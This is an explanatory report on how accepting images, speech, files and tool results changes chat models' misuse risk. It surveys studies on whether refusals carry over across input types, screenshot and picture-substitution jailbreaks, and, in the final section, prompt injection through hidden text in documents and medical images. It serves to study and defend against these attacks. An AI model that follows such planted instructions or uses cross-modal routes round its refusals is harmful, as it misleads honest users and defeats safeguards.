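# Does letting a chat model accept files, voice and images change its misuse risk?

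## How a chat model takes in images, sound, files and tool results

A chat model is a computer program that carries on a conversation by predicting what text should come next, one small piece at a time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users could only type to it. The leading chat models now also accept photographs, speech, documents and results from outside services such as web search and email. Each of these routes into the model is an input channel, and the kind of signal a channel carries (text, image, sound) is its modality.

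People already misused chat models, meaning they used them to cause harm, when typing was the only option. Some of the newer kinds of input may add to that harm, while others may add almost nothing. The difference depends largely on what the model receives when someone attaches a picture or speaks a sentence.

### Images and sound

A chat model handles images, sound, files and tool results in much the same way as text. When a user types a message, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the rest of its work on the sequence of vectors. It calculates how probable each possible next token is. The software running the model then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

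A photograph can therefore enter the model if something turns it into vectors of the same length. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes the usual steps. Software cuts the image into patches of fixed size. A vision encoder, a separate neural network, produces one vector for each patch, and a connector, here a projection layer, converts that vector into the format the language model uses for words. The converted patches join the text tokens in the sequence, with added position signals that roughly preserve where each patch was in the picture. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls this combination of encoder, connector and language model the prevalent design, and *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same three parts for sound.

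Images and sound become long sequences of tokens. According to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a guide for programmers, Anthropic's Claude models use one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, up to about 4,800 tokens for a large image. Google's *Audio understanding* gives a rate of 32 tokens per second for its Gemini models, or 1,920 for a minute of sound. A minute of ordinary speech, typed out, would take perhaps 200 tokens. The extra tokens can carry information that typed text lacks, and Google lists emotion in the voice, birdsong and sirens among the things Gemini can pick out. According to *Images and vision*, OpenAI's model can also process writing that appears inside a picture, so a photograph can be another way to send words.

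Some researchers train a single network on several modalities from the start, instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model. Such a network may still use an encoder. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on mixed text and images, with images turned into tokens by an encoder whose settings stayed fixed during training. The model did better when text and image tokens passed through partly separate layers.

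### Transcribing first, or working from the sound

The older and simpler way to handle speech is a cascaded system, in which one program transcribes what the user said, a language model answers the transcript, and a third program reads the answer aloud. An end-to-end multimodal model processes the sound directly, without a transcript. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) makes much the same distinction. Developers have the same choice with images, since they can have one program describe a picture in words and pass only the description to the language model.

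Cascades remain practical because developers can reuse mature speech recognisers, but *AuRA* (2026) describes the transcript as a bottleneck. If the transcript leaves out a tone of voice or a second person in the room, the language model does not receive that information. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests, describes the opposite design, in which one neural network handles all text, sound and image inputs and outputs.

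*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested four end-to-end speech models against cascades. For three of them, the cascade used the same language model that the speech model contains, so any difference in their answers would come from how they handle sound, not how well they reason. When sorting news stories by topic, one of the models, Ultravox, agreed with its cascade almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When both got a story wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time.

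Billa then removed the part of two models' internal signals that encoded text, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on every task. Removing a random part of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on the news task by only four percentage points. Information about pitch and loudness was still present in the last layers, but the models made little use of it. On recognising emotion and sarcasm, where tone ought to help, the three open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) scored below Billa's strongest cascade in five comparisons out of six. In the sixth, Phi-4-Multimodal scored 61 percent on sarcasm, against the cascade's 60. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose files are not public, did clearly better than the cascade on sarcasm, with 68 percent, but only matched it on emotion.

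So a model built end-to-end can still behave much as if it were working from a transcript. A spoken request would then reach it as something close to a typed one, and speech input would add mainly convenience. This inference is limited, though, because another of Billa's models, Qwen2-Audio, matched its cascade much less closely, and all four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Billa also attributes the neglect of tone to training goals, which a developer can change.

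### Files and tool results

The system usually converts a document before the model receives it. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns each PDF page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. The text alone typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, and one request can hold up to 600 pages. OpenAI's system treats PDFs the same way, according to *File inputs*, but it extracts only the text from Word files and slides, dropping embedded pictures and charts. For spreadsheets, it passes on up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, with a model-written summary. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini receives non-PDF documents as plain text, without charts or formatting.

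The model therefore does not receive exactly what a person sees on the screen. A chart in a slide deck may never reach it. Text extraction can also pick up words that a human reader would overlook, which is one reason attackers hide instructions in files. Long files help attackers too, since few people check 300 pages before uploading them.

Tool results are the least visible channel. A plug-in tool is an outside service that the model can call, such as web search, a mailbox or a program that runs code. To search the web, the model writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, naming the tool and the query. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the search and inserts the reply into the context, the whole sequence of tokens the model is working from. The model then continues from the longer sequence. The user may see only a brief notice that a search took place.

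A chat model receives the user's question and a stranger's web page as tokens in the same sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to treat the parts differently, but this learned separation is much weaker than the barrier that keeps one program on a computer from altering another.

### Misuse risk as a sum

Risk analysts break expected harm into factors that they can estimate separately. Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, whose report Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, presented, use the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For a chat model a shorter version will do:

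misuse risk = the sum, over all harmful uses, of (attempts × chance that the model helps enough to matter × harm)

A new input channel can change this sum in four ways:

- It adds uses. A text-only model can do very little to find out where a stranger took a photograph.
- It raises the chance of success in an old use, for instance when someone who cannot describe a practical problem in words sends a picture of it.
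- It makes attempts cheaper, so that more people try, or the same people try more often.
- It lets in attackers other than the user, because strangers write web pages, emails and documents that the model will process.

Murray and colleagues applied their version to nine kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimates came from experts and, for most scenarios, from language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also did not separate the effects of different input channels. Their result is still a reason to watch all the factors, not only the chance that an attack succeeds, which most safety tests measure.

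In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model safeguards as a delay. They assume that a person who gets the same answers has the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but reaches it later, because evading the safeguards takes time. To use invented figures, suppose someone needs answers to 100 requests and could put five a day to an unguarded model, which would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the total is 60. If a new channel with weaker safeguards cuts those 40 days to 10, the total falls to 30, and the same chance of success comes within reach of everyone who would have given up between day 30 and day 60. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so in their model quicker attempts appear as a higher chance of success. In reality, the number of attempts would probably grow as well.

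The table shows the four routes together for an imaginary assistant that at first accepts only typed text and then also accepts uploaded images and files. All its figures are invented.

| Harmful use | Text only, per year | With uploads, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | 1,000 attempts × 2% × $5,000 = $100,000 | 1,500 attempts × 3% × $5,000 = $225,000 |
| Locating a stranger from a photograph | none | 200 attempts × 10% × $4,000 = $80,000 |
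| Theft by an outsider through instructions hidden in a file | none | 10,000 attempts × 0.1% × $3,000 = $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $335,000 |

Fraudsters can upload a genuine invoice as a template, which raises their success rate from 2 to 3 percent. The work also goes faster, so they make 50 percent more attempts. These increases multiply, so fraud more than doubles.

### Harm compared with what?

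Uploads account for only part of the $235,000 increase, because some of that harm would have happened anyway by other means. Their effect should be measured against the harm that the same people could do without uploads, while they still had the text version of the model and everything else available to them, such as search engines and image editors. Analysts call the difference marginal risk.

Suppose that reverse image search would have located four in five of the strangers in the table. Uploads then account for $16,000 of the $80,000 attributed to locating strangers. Suppose also that ordinary editing software would have produced $50,000 of the extra invoice fraud, which leaves $75,000. All $30,000 of the theft by outsiders through hidden instructions counts, because that attack works only if an assistant processes the file. The marginal risk is therefore $121,000, about half of the apparent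 increase. The theft through hidden instructions, which looked like the smallest item, is now larger than the amount for locating strangers.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) based its framework for judging open-weight models on this comparison. It found that the marginal risk was low for the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools. Those tools include open-weight models themselves, so if a free model that anyone can download already accepts photographs, disabling image upload in one commercial product prevents less harm than it seems to.

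Whether files, voice and images appear to change misuse risk can depend on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures a model's help to novices with biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is sensible for judging whether the model as a whole is dangerous, but it cannot isolate the effect of one channel, such as image upload. A model might far exceed the 2021 tools on typed text alone, with photographs adding nothing. Testers have to compare the same model with image upload on and off to measure what upload adds.

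Outputs complicate this further, because developers often add a new kind of input and a new kind of output together. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑4o gives the example of a user who uploads a clip of someone's voice and asks the model to produce a speech in that voice. This impersonation requires both the uploaded clip and a model that can speak. OpenAI's image generators also accept and edit existing pictures, and the surge of sexualised pictures of real people from the chatbot Grok in 2025–2026 depended on image generation as much as on photo upload. A study that compares a text-only product with one that both accepts and produces images measures their combined effect, so it cannot show how much is due to uploading.

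### Attackers, uplift and success rates

Research on these channels covers two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A jailbreak is an input that the user writes to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party places in material the model processes, and that the model then follows against its user's interest. The victim is typically the user, who may only have asked for a summary of an email. Files and tools leave much more room for prompt injection than text typed by an honest user, which can carry one mainly in passages pasted from elsewhere. The points at which someone can feed in material meant to make a system misbehave are together called its attack surface.

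Researchers mostly report one of two measurements. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. (Clymer and colleagues use the word for the resulting difference in expected damage.) Measuring uplift properly requires human participants and a comparison group, which makes it slow and expensive. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful answer, by the study's own criterion. It costs little to measure, so studies often report it. But an answer can count as harmful and still be wrong or no better than a search result, so a high rate does not by itself imply any uplift.

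Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen collections of test questions for models that accept images. The same model's rate typically differed by over 40 percentage points between collections, and by as much as 80. Averaged over ten models, the rate ranged from under 8 percent on one collection to 44 percent on another. The paper's own collection gave 53 percent, and its hard version gave 73 percent, but it includes only questions that had already drawn a harmful answer from at least one of ten models, which raises the figures.

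The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent, so a tester who allowed one attempt could report 7 percent and a tester who allowed ten could report 50 percent for the same system.

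## Whether refusals hold when the same request arrives as an image or as speech

Developers teach a chat model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good answers, and much of that material is typed text. If a model refuses a typed request for help with a fraud, the user can read the same request aloud or send a photo of it. If the model then helps, its training has not carried over to speech or images, and the new channel has made an existing kind of misuse more likely to succeed.

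There is good reason to expect refusals to carry over to images and speech, since the language model receives both in the same format as words. If the spoken and typed versions of a request produce nearly the same numbers inside the model, its later layers will treat the two alike and refuse both. But a wording that tricks the model in text should then also work when someone reads it aloud. If a model represents speech very differently from text, some of those tricks may not work in speech, but its refusals are also less likely to carry over.

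### A limit on the gap between text and speech

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. Take a set of requests, each in a typed and a spoken version. The typed versions produce one distribution of internal states in the model's middle and later layers, and the spoken versions produce another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The result is:

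if KL(audio‖text) < δ, then the probabilities of an unsafe answer in the two channels differ by at most √(δ/2)

The later layers process an internal state in the same way whether it came from text, an image or speech, so the answers can differ no more than the states do. The KL divergence then gives an upper limit on that difference through Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory.

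With δ = 0.02, the ceiling is √0.01, or 0.10, so a model that gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of the typed requests would give them to at most 15 percent of the spoken ones. With δ = 2, the ceiling is √1, or 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A cascaded system with a perfect transcriber has a divergence of zero, because the language model receives the same text either way.

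Chen and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate the divergence in real models. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimate for one set of adversarial prompts was 0.02, which allows a gap of up to 0.10 between typed and spoken prompts on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The answers averaged 0.84 for typed prompts and 0.75 for spoken ones, a gap of 0.09. For another set, the estimate was 3.33, far too large to give a useful limit, and the gap was 0.26. They found that text attacks read aloud generally worked about as well as attacks designed for sound, and often better.

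Refusals also carried over to speech. When the researchers put 100 clearly harmful requests to five models, the average harmfulness score was 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. The share of answers without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10 percent with typed requests to 26 percent with spoken ones. Most of those extra answers must have contained little of use to an attacker, since the harmfulness score hardly changed.

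Under this bound, a large divergence shows only that the answers could differ. The bound is also limited to averages over a set of requests, so a model could have the same failure rate in both channels while failing on different requests.

### Why pictures are harder than speech

Unlike speech, a photograph of an object cannot repeat a typed sentence word for word, and its harmful meaning may depend on the question that accompanies it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten open-weight models for the individual neurons (single numeric values inside the network) that cause a refusal in such cases.

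The researchers first compared each neuron's value when a model refused a harmful request with its value when the model answered a safe one, and kept the neurons whose values differed most. They then set each of these to its average value on safe requests and checked whether a refusal became less likely, using 300 other neurons as a control. Finally, they silenced the neurons that passed this test and repeated the search, because a network often has backups that take over when the main neurons are disabled.

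For typed requests, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. Using the same search on harmful images, they found between zero and nine neurons, and silencing those had no consistent effect. The models' response to harmful images was spread thinly over many parts of the network.

Li and colleagues asked ten models for the steps of the activity in an image, keeping the question neutral and varying the image. The models refused between 10 and 93 percent of the time when the image showed a harmful scene, and between 62 and 100 percent of the time when it contained harmful words. The likely explanation is that the models read the words, which then triggered refusals learned from text. Similarly, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language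 Models* (2026) identifies explicit harmful text as crucial for activating the internal signal that comes before a refusal.

A photographed sentence is much closer to a typed request than a photographed object is. Studies that count both as "image attacks" can reach very different results depending on the proportion of each.

### How far training on text carries over

The most direct test is to train a model on text alone and then check how it responds in the other channels. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-SafetyBench* with MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open-weight model with weak safeguards. Their benchmark puts the same 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, from plain text to combinations of video, speech and text. They counted harmful answers only among requests the model had understood, because a model that cannot make out a picture would otherwise look safe.

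The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training on each of four public collections of safety examples. In the three right-hand columns, the key harmful phrase is in the image, the speech or both, and the rest of the request is typed.

| Safety training | Typed text | Image of words | Speech | Image and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text only) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
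| PKU-SafeRLHF (text only) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on text carried over only partly to speech and images. Training on the better of the two text collections eliminated 63 percent of the failures on typed requests, 46 percent on spoken requests and 35 percent on image requests. The model still gave harmful answers to four in ten image requests.

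Pan and colleagues stress that training works best in the channel it covers, but their speech results are encouraging for other channels too. The two collections with images contain no sound, yet each removed about two thirds of the failures on speech, more than either text collection did. Perhaps training on two kinds of input teaches a model to respond more to the meaning of a request than to its form, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

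Two of Google's commercial models differed greatly on the same benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 5 percent of requests in a single modality, 8 percent of those that combined text with one other modality, and 11 percent of those that combined text, sound and pictures or video. The figures for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash were 4, 18 and 26 percent. Anyone who tested only single-modality requests would have rated Flash as slightly safer.

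### OpenAI's early tests with images

OpenAI was already training on image versions of harmful requests in 2023, while it was preparing to let the public send pictures to GPT-4. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes two tests of whether images could get around the model's text safeguards.

OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, concerned that software that searches typed messages for suspicious wording cannot search a picture in the same way. At least one of the screenshots worked on an early version of the model. OpenAI then trained the model further and added a separate refusal system. Together, these met the company's internal target of refusing 100 percent of the time on screenshots of a set of requests that the model should refuse.

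The other test replaced up to two words of a harmful request with pictures, so that a photograph of a knife might stand for the word "kill". OpenAI also used this method to make training examples. GPT-4 identified the most harmful phrases, software replaced them with pictures from the web, and human reviewers removed poor substitutions. After training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal evaluation.

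These were good results for 2023, but they do not show that refusal training on text carries over to images by itself, because OpenAI had also trained the model on image versions of harmful requests and added software that extracts and checks text in pictures. The tests also used known jailbreaks and simple substitutions, not new attacks by people trying to get past the finished system.

### The Appen studies: 363 requests with and without an image

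The most closely matched comparison of text and image requests for commercial models comes from Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. It recruited 26 experienced testers, who wrote 363 scenarios intended to draw out harmful answers: 167 about illegal activities, 68 about disinformation and 128 about other unethical behaviour. The testers wrote a text-only version and a text-plus-image version of each scenario, using the same strategy for both.

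Appen put all 726 prompts to four models and later to their four successors. Human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written it or whether the prompt had included an image. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues published the following English-language success rates in *Same Model, Different Weakness* in May 2026.

| Model | With image | Text only |
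|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% |

Among the four newer models, only Pixtral Large showed a credible difference in English between text prompts and versions with images, and it was more vulnerable to text. The image made almost no difference for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps were larger in the older models. GPT-4o failed more than three times as often on text as on the versions with images, while Qwen VL Plus failed more often on the versions with images.

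The design of the prompts explains some of this parity. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, the harmful content stayed in the text and the image was harmless, so the model received a typed harmful request in both versions and would be expected to answer similarly. In another 89, the testers placed the text inside the image, and in the remaining 63 they paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Only these 152 scenarios test whether refusals hold when the harmful content moves into the image. If moving it raised the success rate by 10 points across those 152, and adding an image made no difference in the other 211, the overall rate would rise by only about 4 points.

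Ford and colleagues also had the prompts translated into Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers rated the answers. The five main verbal strategies they compared, such as role play, all worked less well in Spanish than in English. Prompts that relied on a harmful image worked better in Spanish, with odds of success about 1.6 times as high. Ford and colleagues conclude that verbal and visual attacks exploit different weaknesses. Refusals that hold across channels in English may therefore hold less well in another language.

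### Why Appen's two papers disagree

Appen published a separate analysis of the same eight models in February 2026, and its attack success rates for the newer models are higher than the May paper's. The rates for GPT-5 were 27 percent with an image and 26 percent without, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19 and 20 percent. In the February analysis, attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, whereas the May paper reports a fall in the success rate for GPT and almost no change for Claude.

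The two papers' definitions of success match, so they don't explain the difference in results. The May paper counts a success whenever a rater scores an answer above 1. The February paper refers more loosely to successful attacks, but its overall rates equal the share of individual ratings above 1. For GPT-5, 73.4 percent of ratings were "not at all harmful", and the remaining 26.6 percent equals the overall success rate.

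The raters changed between the two papers. Twelve people rated the newer models' English answers for the February paper, but Appen kept only nine of them for the May paper, to match the size and make-up of the Spanish panel. If both papers drew on the same ratings, the three people left out must have found some harm in about 52 percent of GPT-5's answers, while the other nine did so in 18 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures would be about 43 and 11 percent. Including the three stricter raters would therefore have raised the measured rate by half or more.

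The May paper reports that GPT's rate fell from 19.2 to 14.7 percent, but it compares English results for the old model with combined English and Spanish results for the new one. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1 percent, only slightly lower than the old model's. A different panel, of 17 people, had also rated the older models, so a difference in strictness between the panels could look like a change in the models. Pixtral and Qwen improved in both papers, but it is uncertain whether GPT and Claude got better or worse.

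The comparison between channels is more robust because each panel rated both versions of every prompt. With both nine and twelve raters, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 perform almost equally across channels, and Pixtral Large is weaker on text.

The low bar for success matters more. A score of 2 counts as a success, though it means the answer is only mildly harmful, with minor or negligible impact. In the February data, such scores made up 52 percent of GPT-5's successes and 57 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Two channels could therefore have equal success rates even if one produced more of the seriously harmful answers.

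Those data also show why refusal rates alone can mislead. The raters judged nearly three quarters of GPT-5's answers harmless but marked fewer than 1 percent as outright refusals. A study that counted only refusals would have concluded that the model had almost no protection against misuse.

### Open models, including those released in 2026

Other tests found much larger gaps between channels. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that an open model with a written safety reminder gave no harmful answers to a set of typed requests but failed 51.5 percent of the time when the harmful instructions were in images. Two other models in the same test had smaller gaps, of 14 and 19 percentage points.

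*MMAligner* (2026) found that refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.61 percent across four open models when the requests included images. Unclear intent in the image versions is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because two independent models judged the typed and image versions to have the same intent in at least 97 percent of cases.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models released in 2026, and the table shows the percentage of requests each one refused.

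| Model | Harmful text alone | Harmful text plus harmful image | Neutral text plus image of harmful words | Neutral text plus harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |

Putting the harmful words into an image did not easily get around these models' refusals. Replacing the words with a harmful scene worked better, especially against the version of Qwen3.5 that reasons step by step before it answers. But a model can answer a vague question about a picture without saying anything dangerous, so the 50.8 percent does not mean that the model gave harmful help in the other half of cases.

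From results like these, Li and colleagues concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call that conclusion incorrect. They attached a blank white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open-weight models in 22 settings, running some models both with and without a reasoning mode.

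Using both sets of requests let them separate a model's ability to tell harmful from harmless from its general readiness to refuse. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, its refusal threshold is:

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. A lower threshold means more refusals overall. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1 percent of the harmful requests and 40.0 percent of the harmless ones, a threshold of −0.52. Adding the blank image raised those rates to 96.8 and 74.1 percent, a much larger increase for the harmless requests, and lowered the threshold to −1.25.

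The blank image clearly moved the threshold for refusing in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, for instance, refused 93.9 percent of the harmful requests as text alone and 69.6 percent with the blank image. An ordinary photograph usually had a similar effect, so the presence of an image seems to matter more here than its content.

The two teams' data conflict less than their conclusions do. When they tested the same model, their results on harmful requests were often close. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both found that a blank image raised refusals from about 97 to 98.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues found larger effects because they also used harmless requests that sound risky, where a small shift in the refusal threshold changes many answers, and because they tested several models that Li and colleagues did not. The text of a request still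 matters most, since models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests and very few ordinary ones. But an image can change the response in borderline cases, toward refusal in some models and toward compliance in others.

Newer Qwen models were among those whose refusal rates changed least. Qwen3.8-27B refused 98.6 percent of the harmful requests as text and 98.9 percent with the blank image, and Qwen3.5-9B refused about 99 percent in both cases. These are open models, tested without the filters that companies place around commercial products. The commercial models in the matched comparisons above date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the products people use in late 2026.

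Better image understanding could also expose failures that poor understanding now hides. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, tested 11 open models on about 100,000 harmful pairs of images and text in ten languages. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time when the harm was in the text and 32 percent when it was mainly in the image. The two groups contain different requests, so this is not a matched comparison. Among the image attacks, pictures without words succeeded 21 percent of the time, pictures of words 35 percent, and combinations of the two 40 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that words in an image help a model work out what the attacker wants. Even so, the overall success rate fell from 54 to 31 percent across three generations of Qwen models, so greater ability has not made that family less safe.

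### Equal rates can still mean added risk

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.6 percent of the time with an image and 17.7 percent without one. These similar rates don't show that images add no risk, because different requests may have succeeded in each form. If some requests succeed only with an image, an attacker who can try both forms will succeed with more requests than one limited to text.

If every request that succeeds as text also succeeds with an image, trying both gives a success rate of 18.6 percent, no better than using images alone. If no request succeeds in both forms, the rates add up to 36.3 percent. If successes in the two channels are independent, the attacker fails only when both attempts fail, which gives:

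1 − (1 − 0.186) × (1 − 0.177) = 0.33, or 33 percent

These figures are only illustrative, because Appen's rates are shares of individual ratings, not of requests that succeeded. They should also be compared with the success rate of an attacker who has no image upload but tries the typed request twice. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 32 percent of the time, so the image channel would add less than one percentage point.

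Real attempts are not independent. Ford and colleagues found that the scenario affected the outcome more than the choice of model did, which suggests that many of the same requests succeed in both channels. That would put the combined rate nearer to 18.6 percent than to 36.3 percent and make a second typed attempt less useful. The effect of image upload then depends on how often a request succeeds as an image when it would have failed again as text.

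Zhang and colleagues' data allow an estimate of the overlap for one open model, GLM-4.6V-Flash with its reasoning mode off. It refused 79.8 percent of the 655 harmful requests as text and 77.1 percent with a blank image, which is not a clear difference. The published rates and odds imply that about 64 requests refused as text were answered when the image was added, and about 46 changed in the opposite direction. Someone who tried both forms would therefore have received answers to 30 percent of the requests, compared with 20 percent using text alone. If the outcomes had been independent, trying both would have produced answers to 38 percent.

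Some of those 64 requests might also have got through if they had been typed a second time, because the models did not give exactly the same answers when the researchers repeated a run. To measure what the image itself adds, a tester would have to record the result of every request when typed once, typed again, and sent with an image.

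## Uploaded documents and the instructions hidden in them

File upload lets a user give a chat model far more material than anyone would type, which can help users who intend harm. It also lets whoever wrote the material hide instructions in it that may influence the answer, and these mostly harm users who have no bad intent.

### More material from the user

Suppose a thief has 2,000 stolen invoices and wants to know which customers make the largest payments. If pasting each invoice into a chat takes a minute, the job takes 33 hours. Anthropic allows up to 600 PDF pages per request, so four uploads could cover all the invoices if each is one page, provided the text fits within the model's limit. Scanned invoices contain no text to copy, so without uploads the thief would have to retype them or find a program that can read them.

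Developers can try to keep dangerous details out of a model's training data, but that offers no protection when a user uploads a technical library that contains them. The model then only has to condense or reorganise the text it receives. The typed request may also look harmless, because all the sensitive wording is in the attachment.

Upload adds less for a thief who can program. Free software can extract text from most documents, and a short script can feed it to a model piece by piece. The thief could also run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company's limits apply. Upload therefore probably matters most for people without those skills, and for tables, handwriting and diagrams that lose their meaning as plain text. It would add to misuse risk mainly by increasing the number of attempts.

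This argument about convenience is not based on measurement. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups the same model and the same set of harmless records, let only one group upload files, and compare how quickly and accurately each group worked.

### How a document can change the task

Web programmers have long faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an online form. They can prevent it by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database never runs the contents. A chat model has no such separation, because the user's request and the document arrive in one sequence of tokens. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no fixed format, so software can't check a document against one either.

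Suppose a school secretary uploads bids from two caterers and asks which is cheaper. One charges $4,300 including delivery. The other charges $4,100 plus $500 for delivery, and has added a line in white type telling any AI that compares prices to leave delivery out. The system extracts the text of both PDFs, including the white line, and the model may treat that line as part of its task. If so, it compares $4,100 with $4,300 and recommends the second caterer. The secretary sees nothing odd in the answer, and the school pays $300 too much.

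The white type only keeps people from noticing the line. A footnote in ordinary type could have the same effect on the model.

Safeguards against misuse by the user, such as identity checks and account bans, do little here because the secretary is honest and the caterer never needs an account. Training the model to refuse harmful requests also does little, because the model shouldn't refuse an instruction to leave out delivery, which would be reasonable if the secretary had given it.

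Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in a file, because users often want the model to follow some of them. A style guide or a form consists largely of instructions. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless test with an algebra quiz. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the PDF's text also contained a hidden problem. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, both solved the hidden problem in their answer sheets, although they recognised that something about the document was odd. The user had asked for complete answers to the quiz, so solving one more problem looked like part of the task.

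### Cancer images with instructions written into them

A wrong answer can do much more harm in a hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues ran 594 attacks on four models, using liver scans, photographs of melanomas, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked the models to describe each image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. Text placed in an image was large and clear, faint, or tiny.

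| Model | Cancers missed without an injection | Cancers missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues' attack success rate, roughly the increase in missed cancers, ranged from 33 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 67 percent for GPT-4o. Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, so an attacker could mislead those models with text that a doctor would probably overlook. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models.

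The researchers then tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and doing both. None of these defenses helped three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

These results are a poor guide to the risk in a real hospital. The four models date from 2024 and missed many cancers even without an attack, and the overall rates combine instructions in images with instructions in typed text. An attacker would also have to alter the image or the prompt before it reached the model, which Clusmann and colleagues suggest could happen through discs from outside radiologists or malicious browser extensions.

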